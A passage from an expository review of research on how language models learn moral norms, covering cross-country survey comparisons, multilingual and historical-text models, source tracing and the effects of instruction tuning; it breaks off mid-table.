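The model's scores correlate with the six human ratings at 0.78, although it has no information about how the two countries differ. To isolate that information, a researcher could subtract each topic's average over all countries:

country effect(c, t) = score for topic t in country c − average score for topic t over all countries

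The researcher would calculate the country effect once from the model's scores and once from the survey ratings, then correlate the two sets. The model in the example has an effect of zero everywhere, so it would get no credit.

Ramezani and Xu ran another test that removes the topic averages. They checked whether the models' scores varied most across countries on the topics that divide countries most. On the World Values Survey, with one prompt template, the correlation was 0.58 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.73 for GPT-2 Medium. This suggests that both had learned which topics are controversial between countries, though not necessarily which country holds which view. But with the other template, the correlations were 0.23 and −0.36, and neither was statistically significant. For text-davinci-002, the correlation was not significant with either template, and its scores implied that countries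 disagree more about stealing than about abortion.

### Errors by region

The models' scores matched the survey better for rich Western countries than for the rest of the world, and better for Europe, North America and Oceania than for Africa, Asia and South America. Ramezani and Xu conclude that English-language models contain more information about Western norms. They attribute the good results for Europe to its similarity to North America, as the two continents' ratings correlate at 0.94.

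Part of the regional gap may have a statistical cause. If people in a country condemn divorce, casual sex and homosexuality, they rate them closer to stealing, so the country's ratings vary less across topics. As with the contested topics discussed earlier, errors of the same size produce a lower correlation when ratings vary less.

All three GPT-2 models scored abortion, suicide, political violence and violence against other people as more acceptable in countries outside the rich West than people there consider them. For rich Western countries, they scored homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable than people there do. Text-davinci-002 made similar errors, and also overestimated how acceptable people outside the rich West find it for a man to beat his wife.

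A model that mostly ignores the country's name would make many of these errors. In the example above, it gives divorce a score of +0.1 everywhere, which is too low for country A and too high for country B. This could explain why the models underestimated Western acceptance of homosexuality and overestimated acceptance of abortion elsewhere. A strong bias towards Western norms would instead have made the scores for Western countries accurate.

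Flattening explains the errors about violence less well, because countries hardly differ in how they rate it. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English text often mentions political violence in connection with non-English-speaking countries, so a model may infer that people there approve of it. This harmful stereotype would be a plausible result of learning about a country from outsiders' news reports. But they list only the acts that the models scored too favorably outside the rich West and those they scored too harshly within it. A model that underestimated how strongly people in every country condemn violence would produce the same list.

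### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the surveys

Ramezani and Xu also tried to teach the smallest GPT-2 the missing norms. They turned individual survey answers into sentences such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable", using up to 100 answers for each combination of topic and country. They held out some combinations, countries or topics for testing. The table gives the results for the World Values Survey.

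| Held out for testing | Correlation before | Correlation after | Correlation on widely shared norms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of combinations | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 11 countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 4 topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Fine-tuning improved results for new countries, but the model had already seen answers on all 19 topics from the other 44 countries, so it could do well by repeating the usual rating for each topic. New topics were harder, and the correlation of 0.51 is based on only four of them. Fine-tuning helped in every group of countries, but a gap between Western and non-Western countries remained.

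Fine-tuning on survey data weakened the correlation between GPT-2's scores and the Darmstadt group's widely shared norms, as the last column shows. The correlation was 0.80 before fine-tuning, about 0.71 after training on the World Values Survey, and between 0.61 and 0.67 after training on Pew. Ramezani and Xu describe this as a trade-off between knowledge of many cultures and knowledge of English-speakers' norms. The drop may have a simpler explanation, since intensive training on a few topics in one sentence format can make a small model worse at scoring other phrases, whatever the cultural content.

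### Base and tuned models in later tests

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 20 models. The paper emphasizes that large or instruction-tuned models often did best. The table gives correlations with the World Values Survey and separates base models from tuned ones where their status is clear.

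| Base model | Correlation | Tuned model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.21 | GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 |
| OPT 350M | −0.16 | Falcon 40B | 0.39 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | −0.08 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 |
| BLOOM 176B | −0.05 | Dolly 12B | −0.25 |

None of these base models does well, and size does not help. BLOOM has about 1,500 times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2 but a lower correlation. Some tuned models do much better, but Llama 3.3 and Dolly show that tuning alone is not enough. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because it includes no model in both base and tuned versions at the same size. GPT-4o had an easier task too, since the researchers asked it directly for a number between −1 and 1 instead of comparing word probabilities.

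These figures are less reliable than one might expect from the number of models tested. GPT-2 Large scored 0.01 here but 0.21 in the earlier study, which used the same survey and word pairs. One reason may be that Mohammadi and colleagues used both prompt templates, including the one that had already produced a negative correlation. Another may be that they recorded missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so "don't know" counted as stronger condemnation than "never justifiable". If 80 people answer 5 and 20 do not answer, the average falls from 5 to 4, and the country's rating falls from −0.11 to −0.33.

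The study's list of the hardest topics is also misleading. The average error was 0.95 for political violence and 0.84 for stealing, but 0.36 for the death penalty. The researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from −1 to 1. Many of the rescaled scores probably lie near the middle, far from people's ratings of acts that nearly everyone condemns. Large errors on stealing therefore don't show that the models failed to learn that people disapprove of it.

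*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, from the same group, examined differences between countries. It tested five models from the GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen families, each with at most 774 million weights. The average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey, but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. This suggests that the models understate the differences, although probabilities and survey answers have no natural common unit.

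Two other results from that study do not depend on units. The topics where the models' scores varied most were not the ones where countries disagree most, and two of the models treated homosexuality as one of the least divisive topics. The researchers also had the models complete sentences about whether people in two countries judge a topic similarly. The models were right 49% to 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-2 Large and Qwen nearly always gave the same answer.

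The base models in the first study's table date from 2022 or earlier. It is unclear whether some of the newer models, such as Llama 3 8B (0.16) and Llama 2 70B (−0.33), are base models. The results therefore show either that several older base models had learned little about differences between countries, or that short prompts failed to reveal what they had learned. A current base model could do much better, as larger models did on the colors of everyday objects.

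### Multilingual models

If English text mostly describes other countries from outside, a model trained on many languages might learn those countries' norms from people who live there. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested this with three multilingual base models: XLM, XLM-R and a version of BERT. They turned World Values Survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences, translated them into 13 languages, and matched each language to one country, such as Romanian to Romania and Bengali to Bangladesh.

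They then compared how the models and the survey ranked the 13 countries. On the survey's ethical values questions, the rank correlations were 0.04, −0.02 and 0.03. With so few countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate match, but correlations this close to zero are no evidence of one.

The three models' scores differed between languages. On ethical values, the models agreed with each other (correlations of 0.47 to 0.79) much better than with the survey. Something other than national opinion must have influenced all three, perhaps the translations, how common the answer words are in each language, or the limited group of people who write Wikipedia. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) later adapted these questions to study how fine-tuning shifts cultural values in multilingual models.

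Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, tested the Darmstadt group's moral direction in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. They also tested plain BERT, which the original study had not done. When they averaged the token vectors of an English BERT that had not been trained on labeled sentence pairs, its moral direction correlated with human answers at only −0.13. For XLM-R, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.10 depending on the language.

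After the models were trained on sentence pairs in each language, the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86. The original result of 0.79 therefore depended heavily on the sentence training. Even without it, a Chinese BERT reached 0.70, and multilingual BERT reached 0.65 in English and 0.62 in Chinese.

The trained versions gave similar scores in all five languages, but the phrases came from a study that was not designed to reveal cultural differences. The models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire differed between languages, but not in the way that people's scores differ between the corresponding countries.

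Many of the differences came from language errors. XLM-R gave "I'll strangle you!" a score of −0.62 in English and +0.90 in German. It also scored the German for "pure poison" as good, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift". Czech phrases about crowbars and murderers received positive scores. A researcher who looked only at the average scores might mistake these errors for German or Czech attitudes.

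Some evidence also suggested that English influences the other languages. German and English scores correlated at 0.89 when they came from separate models and at 0.95 when both came from XLM-R. For Chinese and English, the correlation rose from 0.91 to 0.94. These increases are small and could have other causes, but they fit the suspicion that a multilingual model partly applies English associations to other languages.

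Newer models still do best in English. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion weights in six languages. Their most useful dataset, UniMoral, contains judgments collected separately from speakers of each language. The models' score is a weighted F1, which resembles accuracy and reaches 1 when every verdict matches the speakers' judgments.

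| Language | Match with its own speakers' judgments |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation cannot explain this gap, because the test items and judgments were native to each language. A model would produce such a ranking if it applied English speakers' norms to everyone, or if it read Hindi poorly. Translating the Hindi dilemmas into English and comparing the answers with the Hindi speakers' judgments would help separate these explanations. Farid and colleagues, who also traced answers to training documents, asked the models to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The results are therefore better evidence about models that can follow instructions than about text prediction alone.

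### The "American accent"

The best-known claim about which country's norms a model defaults to comes from Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*. They gave GPT-3 texts that express a clear value, including some that conflict with majority opinion in the United States, and checked whether that value changed in the model's output. It sometimes did, and they noted when the new value was closer to dominant American views in the World Values Survey.

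One proposed explanation is the makeup of the training text. Over 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, compared with about 45% of the internet, and only about 5% of people speak English as their first language. People who are poor, old or live in rural areas are less likely to be online, so even a model trained on the whole internet in every language would under-represent them.

These figures make a bias towards English speakers likely, but they do not show that the bias is American. People in India, Nigeria and Australia also write in English, so the language of a text does not show where its author lives. The comparison of inputs and outputs is more direct evidence. However, the researchers selected the texts and interpreted the changes themselves, so the study shows that such changes can happen but not how often. The rewritten version of the study in *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson,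 2026) describes its evidence as exploratory.

The same thesis compares the probabilities that Google's PaLM gave to survey answers with the answers of people in different countries. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbors, PaLM was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands, which we would not expect if it simply defaulted to liberal Western norms. But this is only one question, and Johnson also found that PaLM's answers depended on whether a prompt used the word "important" or "unimportant".

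Researchers could identify a model's default by comparing its scores from prompts that name no country with each country's ratings separately. Ramezani and Xu compared these scores with all countries' ratings at once, which shows how well a default fits the world as a whole but not which country it fits best. Even if one country clearly fit best, the result would need careful interpretation, because European and North American ratings are so similar that a model that matched the United States would probably match several European countries almost as well.

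### Country as a stand-in for culture

These studies use countries because surveys report results by country. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that country-level results do not represent all the cultures within a country, and that their group of countries outside the rich West includes very different religious traditions. Arora and colleagues add that matching one language to one country ignores minorities and people who have emigrated. The problem is even greater for Arabic, English and Chinese, which people write in many societies.

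Differences within a country can also be larger than differences between countries. In the human data that Hämmerl and colleagues collected, people in Germany, the United States and the Czech Republic seemed to differ more by individual or by politics than by country. The average Chinese respondent resembled a Western conservative. The samples came mostly from universities, so they represent whole populations poorly, but they show that a national average can be a poor guide to one person's views.

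Suppose 60% of people in country A accept an act and 40% reject it, while the shares in country B are reversed. On the Pew scale, A scores +0.2 and B scores −0.2. Two people picked at random, one from each country, will agree 48% of the time, and 16% of the time the person from B will accept the act while the person from A rejects it. A model that reproduced both averages perfectly would pass every test in this section, but if it assumed that everyone in a country held the majority view, it would be wrong about 40% of the people there.

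Surveys and text also record different opinions. Arora and colleagues cite evidence that people express different opinions on Twitter than in surveys. This reporting bias most easily distorts the norms on contested acts, which are also the acts on which countries differ most.

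## Which eras and genres the norms come from

Moral norms differ between eras and kinds of writing as well as between countries. A model may learn from sermons, novels, court records and forum posts written centuries apart, whose writers did not all condemn the same things. Researchers can test how much this matters by changing the text a model learns from and checking whether its moral scores change.

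### Retraining an encoder on old books, news and scripture

In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues retrained the Universal Sentence Encoder separately on seven collections of English text and used each version in the Moral Choice Machine, their question-and-answer method for scoring actions. Three collections contained Reuters news, from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09. Three contained books from the British Library, published in 1510–1699, 1700–1799 and 1800–1899. The last combined four religious books, including the Bible and the Quran, with the constitutions of 193 countries. The main training task was to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence.

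The table gives each action's rank among the 125, from 1 (most positive) to 125 (most negative), because raw scores are hard to compare between collections. After training on scripture and constitutions, for example, every action scored above zero. The table leaves out the 1987 news, a very small collection that lacks many of the actions.

| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Scripture and constitutions |
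|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal money | 103 | 104 | 112 | 122 | 101 | 110 |
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 123 | 84 | 67 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 19 | 27 | 11 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 115 | 125 | 96 |
| Have a gun to defend myself | 28 | 30 | 120 | 82 | 97 | 103 |
| Trust a machine | 97 | 121 | 13 | 86 | 56 | 118 |

Stealing money ranked low in every collection. Divorcing one's wife fell 95 places from 18th-century to 19th-century books, and trusting a machine rose 108. Some changes seem to reflect real differences between sources. Going to church ranked 11th after training on scripture and constitutions, and going to work and going to school ranked second and third after training on news from 2008–09.

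Other results make little sense as a history of morals. In 18th-century books, the five most positive actions included marrying a rich man or a rich woman and divorcing a rich husband or a rich wife. Few writers can have recommended marriage and divorce equally, so the encoder was probably responding to wealth or marriage as a topic. Torturing a friend ranked third in the oldest books, and "be moral" ranked 121st after training on scripture and constitutions. Schramowski and colleagues write that all the collections show killing people as extremely negative, but it ranked near the middle in two of them.

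Part of the problem is that the researchers started from an encoder already trained on modern text. "Travel to Germany" came second after training on scripture and constitutions, although the phrase does not appear in them. Its score must come from the encoder's earlier training or from a general shift caused by the retraining. The collections also range in size from about 107,000 sentences of 1987 news to 231 million sentences of 19th-century books. Comparing those books with recent news changes both the era and the genre.

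Retraining the encoder on two random halves of the same collection would be a useful control, because it would show how far the ranks move when neither era nor genre changes. Without this control, the experiment is good evidence that the training text affects moral scores, but weak evidence of what writers in any period thought was right.

### Slavery in two centuries of books

Computing word vectors separately for each decade avoids leftover influence from modern training text. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used two existing sets of such vectors. One came from about 850 billion tokens of Google's digitized books from 1800 to 1999, the other from a smaller, genre-balanced collection of American English. Directions in separately trained sets of vectors aren't directly comparable, so the method rotates each decade's vectors to align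 them with the others.

Xie and colleagues then took lists of virtue and vice words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary and averaged the vectors in each list. If d₊ is a word's distance from the average virtue vector and d₋ its distance from the average vice vector, its score is:

P(virtue) = exp(−d₊) / [exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋)]

A word equally distant from virtue and vice scores 0.50. If its distances later become 1.2 from virtue and 0.9 from vice (invented numbers), its score falls to 0.43. The researchers left out one dictionary word at a time, classified it with the 1990s vectors from Google's books, and got 90% of the words right.

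In the early 1800s, "slavery" lay near the border between virtue and vice. Over the next two centuries it moved toward the center of the vice words, with a drop around the 1860s, during the American Civil War. This matches the history of opinion much better than the Moral Choice Machine's results on divorce do. The early position is harder to interpret, because a word can be near the border if writers disagree about it or if most discuss it without judging it, for instance as a matter of trade or law.

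The researchers also searched for the words that had moved fastest. "Propaganda" moved fastest towards vice, which fits its modern reputation. But the top ten also included "cheerfulness", "seriousness" and "exertion", and English speakers probably didn't come to see cheerfulness as a vice. People may simply have started using these words in different contexts, or the mix of genres in Google's collection may have changed. The result for slavery is more believable because historians have independent evidence for it. It would be risky to rely on this method alone as evidence of a moral change.

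### Models trained only on old text

A vector for "slavery" cannot show how writers judged a particular act, such as hiding someone who had escaped. A language model can score whole sentences, but most were trained on modern text. The easiest solution would be to tell a modern model to write as if it were 1913.

This works poorly even for style, as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They had GPT-4o continue passages from books of 1905–1914 and used a classifier to estimate each continuation's date. They compared the estimated dates with those for real passages, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example passage in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty. GPT-1914, a much smaller model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

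Fine-tuning a modern model on period text brought the score down to 0.002, but expert readers could still tell the difference. Asked to pick the authentic passage from four texts, they chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's text 30% of the time. The study did not measure moral judgments, but if a modern model cannot drop its modern style on request, its modern norms may persist too.

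Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

| Model | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 |
| Ranke-4B (several versions) | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion tokens from books of 1880 to 1914 |
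| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 349 million | 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 |

Keeping later text out of a historical model's training data is difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the text for TypewriterLM. They also report that talkie correctly names the US president of 1936, six years after its cutoff. If facts from the 1930s got into its training text, some later attitudes may have too.

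The developers have mostly tested whether these models have learned the language and facts of their period. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, reports that his largest Polish model's loss is about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period, so it gives each byte of the later words a probability about 8.6 times lower (2^3.1 ≈ 8.6). He warns that his models reproduce the prejudices of the time, including antisemitic statements. That is to be expected from such text, but the warning does not measure how often it happens or how the models judge other conduct.

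The best way to isolate the effect of the text is to compare talkie with its twin, a model with the same architecture and training budget but trained on the modern web. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both on *Chronologic*, a benchmark of 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. For each question, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the real answer from the period than to wrong or anachronistic ones.

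| Type of question | talkie-1930 | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage for a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The difference must come largely from the training text, because the two models are otherwise so similar. But the benchmark measures how well a model represents the period in general, not whether the models' moral judgments differ. Researchers could test that by comparing the log-probabilities the two models assign to the same moral sentences.

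### Talkie's verdicts and old Gallup polls

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected moral verdicts from talkie for an experiment on whether talking to the model changes people's beliefs about moral decline. They started with about 420 survey questions and kept 12 that a reader in 1930 would have understood. Eight were Gallup questions from 1936 to 1969, and four came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and paid work for married women.

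The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". They prompted talkie to complete it with a one-word judgment, then to give a reason. They repeated this 25 times for each item with random sampling and counted the side that appeared most often in the answers as talkie's position. On spanking and euthanasia, the answers were divided between the two sides.

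Talkie's position matched the direction of the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup items. The poll results were not used to choose the items or talkie's answers, so the agreement was not built in. The result is five out of seven if abortion is excluded because the 1962 poll concerned a specific case and the study's sentence was general.

This is very little evidence that talkie reflects public opinion. Coin flips would match at least five of the eight polls 36% of the time, and at least five of the seven 23% of the time. Checking only the direction also discards information, because a poll that split 51 to 49 counts as much as one that split 95 to 5.

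Another problem is that every poll is later than talkie's training text, because Gallup only began polling in 1935. The question on sex before marriage dates from 1969. A mismatch could mean that talkie misrepresents its period or that opinion changed between then and the poll. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the agreement as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test against opinion in its own era.

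They also compared talkie with GPT-5.5, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of the 12 items. This is the largest measured moral difference between an old-text model and a modern one in these studies, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text because GPT-5.5 is a tuned assistant. In 94 of 300 initial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers made it choose between two options. They had also picked contested topics, on which the models were likely to differ. It is unclear whether talkie is instruction-tuned too, because their descriptions of it conflict. They recommend the web-trained twin as a closer comparison for future studies.

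### What survives in an archive

Even perfect agreement between talkie and the books of 1930 would not show what people believed in 1930. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that historical language models represent surviving archives, not past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation shape those archives.

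The paper proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims. The slavery result can illustrate the difference. The vectors directly support the textual claim that books from the 1860s use "slavery" in contexts closer to vice words than earlier books do. The discursive claim that condemnation had become the usual way to discuss slavery in public would require evidence that the books represent public debate. The population-level claim that most Americans thought slavery was wrong would require evidence about people who never published anything.

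The views in surviving texts can differ greatly from those of the population. Suppose a town has 100 landowners and 900 laborers, and 80% of the landowners and 20% of the laborers condemn strikes. That is 260 of the 1,000 residents, or 26%. If 50 texts by landowners and 10 by laborers survive, and the writers are typical of their groups, 42 of the 60 texts, or 70%, condemn strikes. A model that learned the views in these texts perfectly could still present a minority view as the town's norm.

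This can happen without anyone distorting their opinion. Reporting bias concerns what people choose to write down, whereas here most of the laborers may have been unable to write or to get their writing published and kept. Writing about talkie, Yakura and colleagues similarly note that surviving text over-represents literate people connected to institutions, and that scanning and text recognition can add to the bias.

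TypewriterLM was trained on a narrow archive. Digitized books from Harvard Library's collections make up 97.68% of the text, parliamentary debates 0.36%, court proceedings 0.07%, and collections of dialogues and pamphlets less than 0.01% each. The books cover many subjects, but they are what a university library collected, and they probably contain little of how ordinary people scolded their children or gossiped about neighbors. More court records would add the words of people who wrote no books, though mostly about accusations of crime.

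A collection's contents also depend on which texts its builder can download. Most of the documents in Kocur's Polish collection are issues of periodicals, so its balance of genres is very different from TypewriterLM's. But the collection lacks the holdings of Poland's National Library, which he considers the best source of period newspapers, because he could not download their text when he built it. If a Polish and an English model judged an act differently, the cause could be the country, the genre or which texts were available to download.

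Underwood and colleagues add that a model may blur the differences between the people who did write. They point out that people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now, so a "Victorian" answer is likely to be a caricature. Their benchmark therefore specifies a context for each question, such as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Moral tests could do the same, because the average view of all the writers whose work survives from an era may be one that very few of them held.

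This objection limits what historians can learn from the models more than it weakens the claim that models absorb norms from text, since it fits the view that models absorb what gets written down. It also applies in part to modern models, because the web over-represents some people and subjects too. But researchers can compare a modern model with current surveys, and they can't do the same for 1850 because nobody polled the public then.

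### Tracing a modern model's answers

Researchers can also search a modern model's training text for passages similar to its answers. This requires open training data, which few developers provide. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 moral answers in six languages using OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training documents.

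Only about 3% of the text in the model's answers overlapped word for word with training documents, and the figure was similarly low in every language. The sources varied considerably in kind, training stage and cultural origin depending on the language of the answer. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model forms general moral ideas from varied sources instead of copying passages. The low overlap counts against simple copying, but a close paraphrase of a single advice column would also have little word-for-word overlap, so the result does not show how general the ideas are.

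A match between a model's answer and a pretraining document does not prove that the document influenced the answer. Suppose a matching tool finds the phrase "it is wrong to take advantage of" in both an answer and a forum post. Thousands of other documents may contain the same phrase, and the model would probably have produced it without that post. The model may have learned the norm against exploitation from novels that never use those words. Because matching finds shared wording, a count of matched sources can overstate the influence of genres full of stock phrases and miss the influence of genres that convey norms through stories.

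Influence concerns what would have happened without the document. Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, measured this for news coverage. They estimated how positively or negatively newspaper articles portrayed someone, such as Bill Clinton, before and after a sudden change. They then removed a set of articles D and calculated how much of the change remained:

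remaining change = | average after the change, without D − average before the change |

Suppose the average score was 0.60 before a scandal and 0.42 over the ten articles after it. If three of the ten score 0.10 each, removing them raises the later average to 0.56, only 0.04 below the earlier one. If the three removed articles score 0.50 each instead, the later average falls to 0.39, which is 0.21 below. The articles that score 0.10 explain most of the change, even though both sets mention the same person.

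Removing an article is easy here because the result is an average over articles. In a language model, all documents change the same weights, so the most reliable test is to retrain the model without the documents in question. In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues proposed removing or adding text in this way. Underwood and colleagues suggest that historians could fine-tune models with and without the "New Woman" novels of the early 20th century and compare their answers to questions about marriage.

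Pretraining a large modern model again for every genre would be far too expensive, but small models are cheap to train. Underwood and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-1914 at $1,440, and Kocur trained all his Polish models for about $104. Even the smallest GPT-2, which is smaller than GPT-1914, matched human ratings of widely shared norms fairly well. Researchers could therefore train one small model on a mixed collection and another on an equal amount of text from the same collection without its novels or sermons, then measure which moral scores change.

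## What instruction tuning changes in moral representations

A base model's moral rankings matter to most users only if they persist after the model is trained to be an assistant. One view is that this later training mostly selects and redirects what the model learned in pretraining. Laubrock traces a general version of this idea to Zhou and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and later learns mainly how to format and phrase its answers. Consistent with this, a few well-chosen examples in a prompt can make a base model behave much like an assistant. The opposing view is that later training changes moral judgment so much that the base model's norms matter little. Developers choose the example answers and write the instructions for raters, so two companies could turn the same base model into assistants that disagree about right and wrong.

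Researchers can test both positions by comparing base models with the tuned models made from them. If tuning only redirects, the tuned model should separate moral concerns much as the base model does, and changes in its answers should come from components the base model already had. If tuning reshapes moral judgment, verdicts should depend more on the developer's training recipe than on the base model. Both predictions could be correct, because a model could keep its representations and still change its verdicts. Most released tuned models have had both instruction tuning and preference training, so these comparisons usually cannot separate their effects.

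### Moral foundations before and after tuning

In the broadest comparison, Yu and colleagues measured how well their foundation vectors separate labeled Reddit posts from comparison posts in seven matched pairs of base and tuned models. For each foundation, they found the layer with the best separation in the base model, then measured the separation in the same layer of the tuned model.

| Model | Change in separation after tuning, in standard deviations |
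|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care rose by 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | Sanctity rose by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five foundations fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3 30B | Mostly small decreases |

The base models' distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, so some of these changes are large. But tuning did not erase the separation even in Qwen2.5 7B, where it fell most. That model averaged 0.59 before tuning and lost at most 0.34 on any foundation, so its average afterward was at least 0.25.

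The choice of layer makes the tuned models look somewhat worse than they are. A base model's best layer has a high value partly by chance, and the tuned model's best layer may be different. Some decline would therefore appear even if tuning had changed nothing, so the increases in Llama and Mistral are more convincing than the decreases in Qwen. The decreases are probably not just an artifact, though, because the tuned Qwen2.5 models typically still had lower or similar peaks when Yu and colleagues compared each model's own best layer.

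Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning selectively "rewires" moral structure that pretraining created. Their results support the claim that the structure existed before tuning, but they are weaker evidence of rewiring, because a separation can change in strength without changing direction. Applying the base model's vector to the tuned model's hidden states would directly test whether the direction changed. In Qian and colleagues' steering experiment, a truthfulness vector from halfway through pretraining still worked in the finished chat model, which suggests that a moral direction could also survive tuning.

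Another of their results seems to show a change in moral priorities. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, sparse autoencoder features matched the fairness and loyalty vectors best, while in the tuned version they matched care and sanctity best. However, the base model's autoencoder was trained on ordinary pretraining text, and the tuned model's on a mixture that included chat data. Different training text can produce different features, so the shift may be due more to the autoencoders than to changes in Llama.

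### Direction reversal and steering

In some layers, the median post about a moral foundation such as loyalty scores lower on that foundation's vector than the median comparison post, the reverse of the expected order. Yu and colleagues call this direction reversal and report the share of layers where it happens, averaged over the five foundations.

Instruction tuning reduced the share of layer-foundation combinations with a reversal from 33% to 4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 3% in Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller model has 32 layers, which gives 160 combinations across the five foundations, and the number with a reversal fell from about 53 to about 6. No other model family showed an effect of this size, and the share did not fall in two of the seven pairs.

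The vector separates text about a moral foundation from text about conventions, so a reversal does not mean that a layer confuses right with wrong. A post can be about loyalty whether it praises a friend or condemns a traitor. For this reason, Yu and colleagues' description of the fall in reversals in Llama as a commitment to consistent "moral polarity" is misleading. Some reversals also mean very little because the two groups barely differ. In the late layers of the small Llama base model, the separation for loyalty fluctuated around zero, where a tiny change can flip the sign. The fall does show that vectors computed from short vignettes apply more consistently to Reddit posts after tuning.

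Tuning also changed how strongly steering with the vectors affects questionnaire answers. The slope of this effect rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B. At the strongest setting, steering moves the tuned Mistral model's score by about half a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 points before tuning. In all four Qwen pairs, tuning reduced the slope to between a quarter and a half of its former value.

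Developers' tuning recipes may differ in how much they connect these directions to a model's answers. This explanation is more plausible than tuned models being better at answering questionnaires, which would make their ratings respond more to anything that affects how they process an item. Qwen's tuning should have improved the same skill, so that skill cannot explain the Qwen results. Tuning also does not make models easier to disturb in general. The strongest steering lowered the Mistral base model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test by about 2 percentage points, but changed the tuned version's by at most 0.3. Yu and colleagues steered each model at its own best layer, which may account for some of the difference.

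### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but the model uses it for an answer only if changing that information alone would change the answer. A simple formula shows how information can be present without being used. In the final layer, leaving aside a rescaling step, a model's preference for "Yes" over "No" is:

log [P(Yes) / P(No)] = **h** · **j**

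Here **h** is the hidden state and **j** is the model's output vector for "Yes" minus its output vector for "No". If describing an event more sympathetically adds a vector **f** to the hidden state, the preference changes by:

**f** · **j** = length of **f** × length of **j** × cos(**f**, **j**)

When **f** and **j** are at right angles, the cosine between them is zero and the answer stays the same, however easily a probe can detect **f**. Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional example, that **j** is (1, 0), the sympathetic version of a story is at (0, 1) and the condemning version is at (0, −1). A probe can distinguish the versions perfectly by their second coordinate, but both give a preference of 0. If tuning moves them to (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, −1), the probe does no better than before, but the preferences become 0.3 and −0.3 and the cosine rises from 0 to about 0.29.

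In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz report a similar change in Google's Gemma-3-4B. They wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. For example, the man who unleashes a mass killing to save his people narrates one version of it, and a refugee boy caught in its path narrates another. The researchers asked the base and tuned models whether the actions were justified and compared each model's preference for "Yes" between the sympathetic and condemning versions.

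| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
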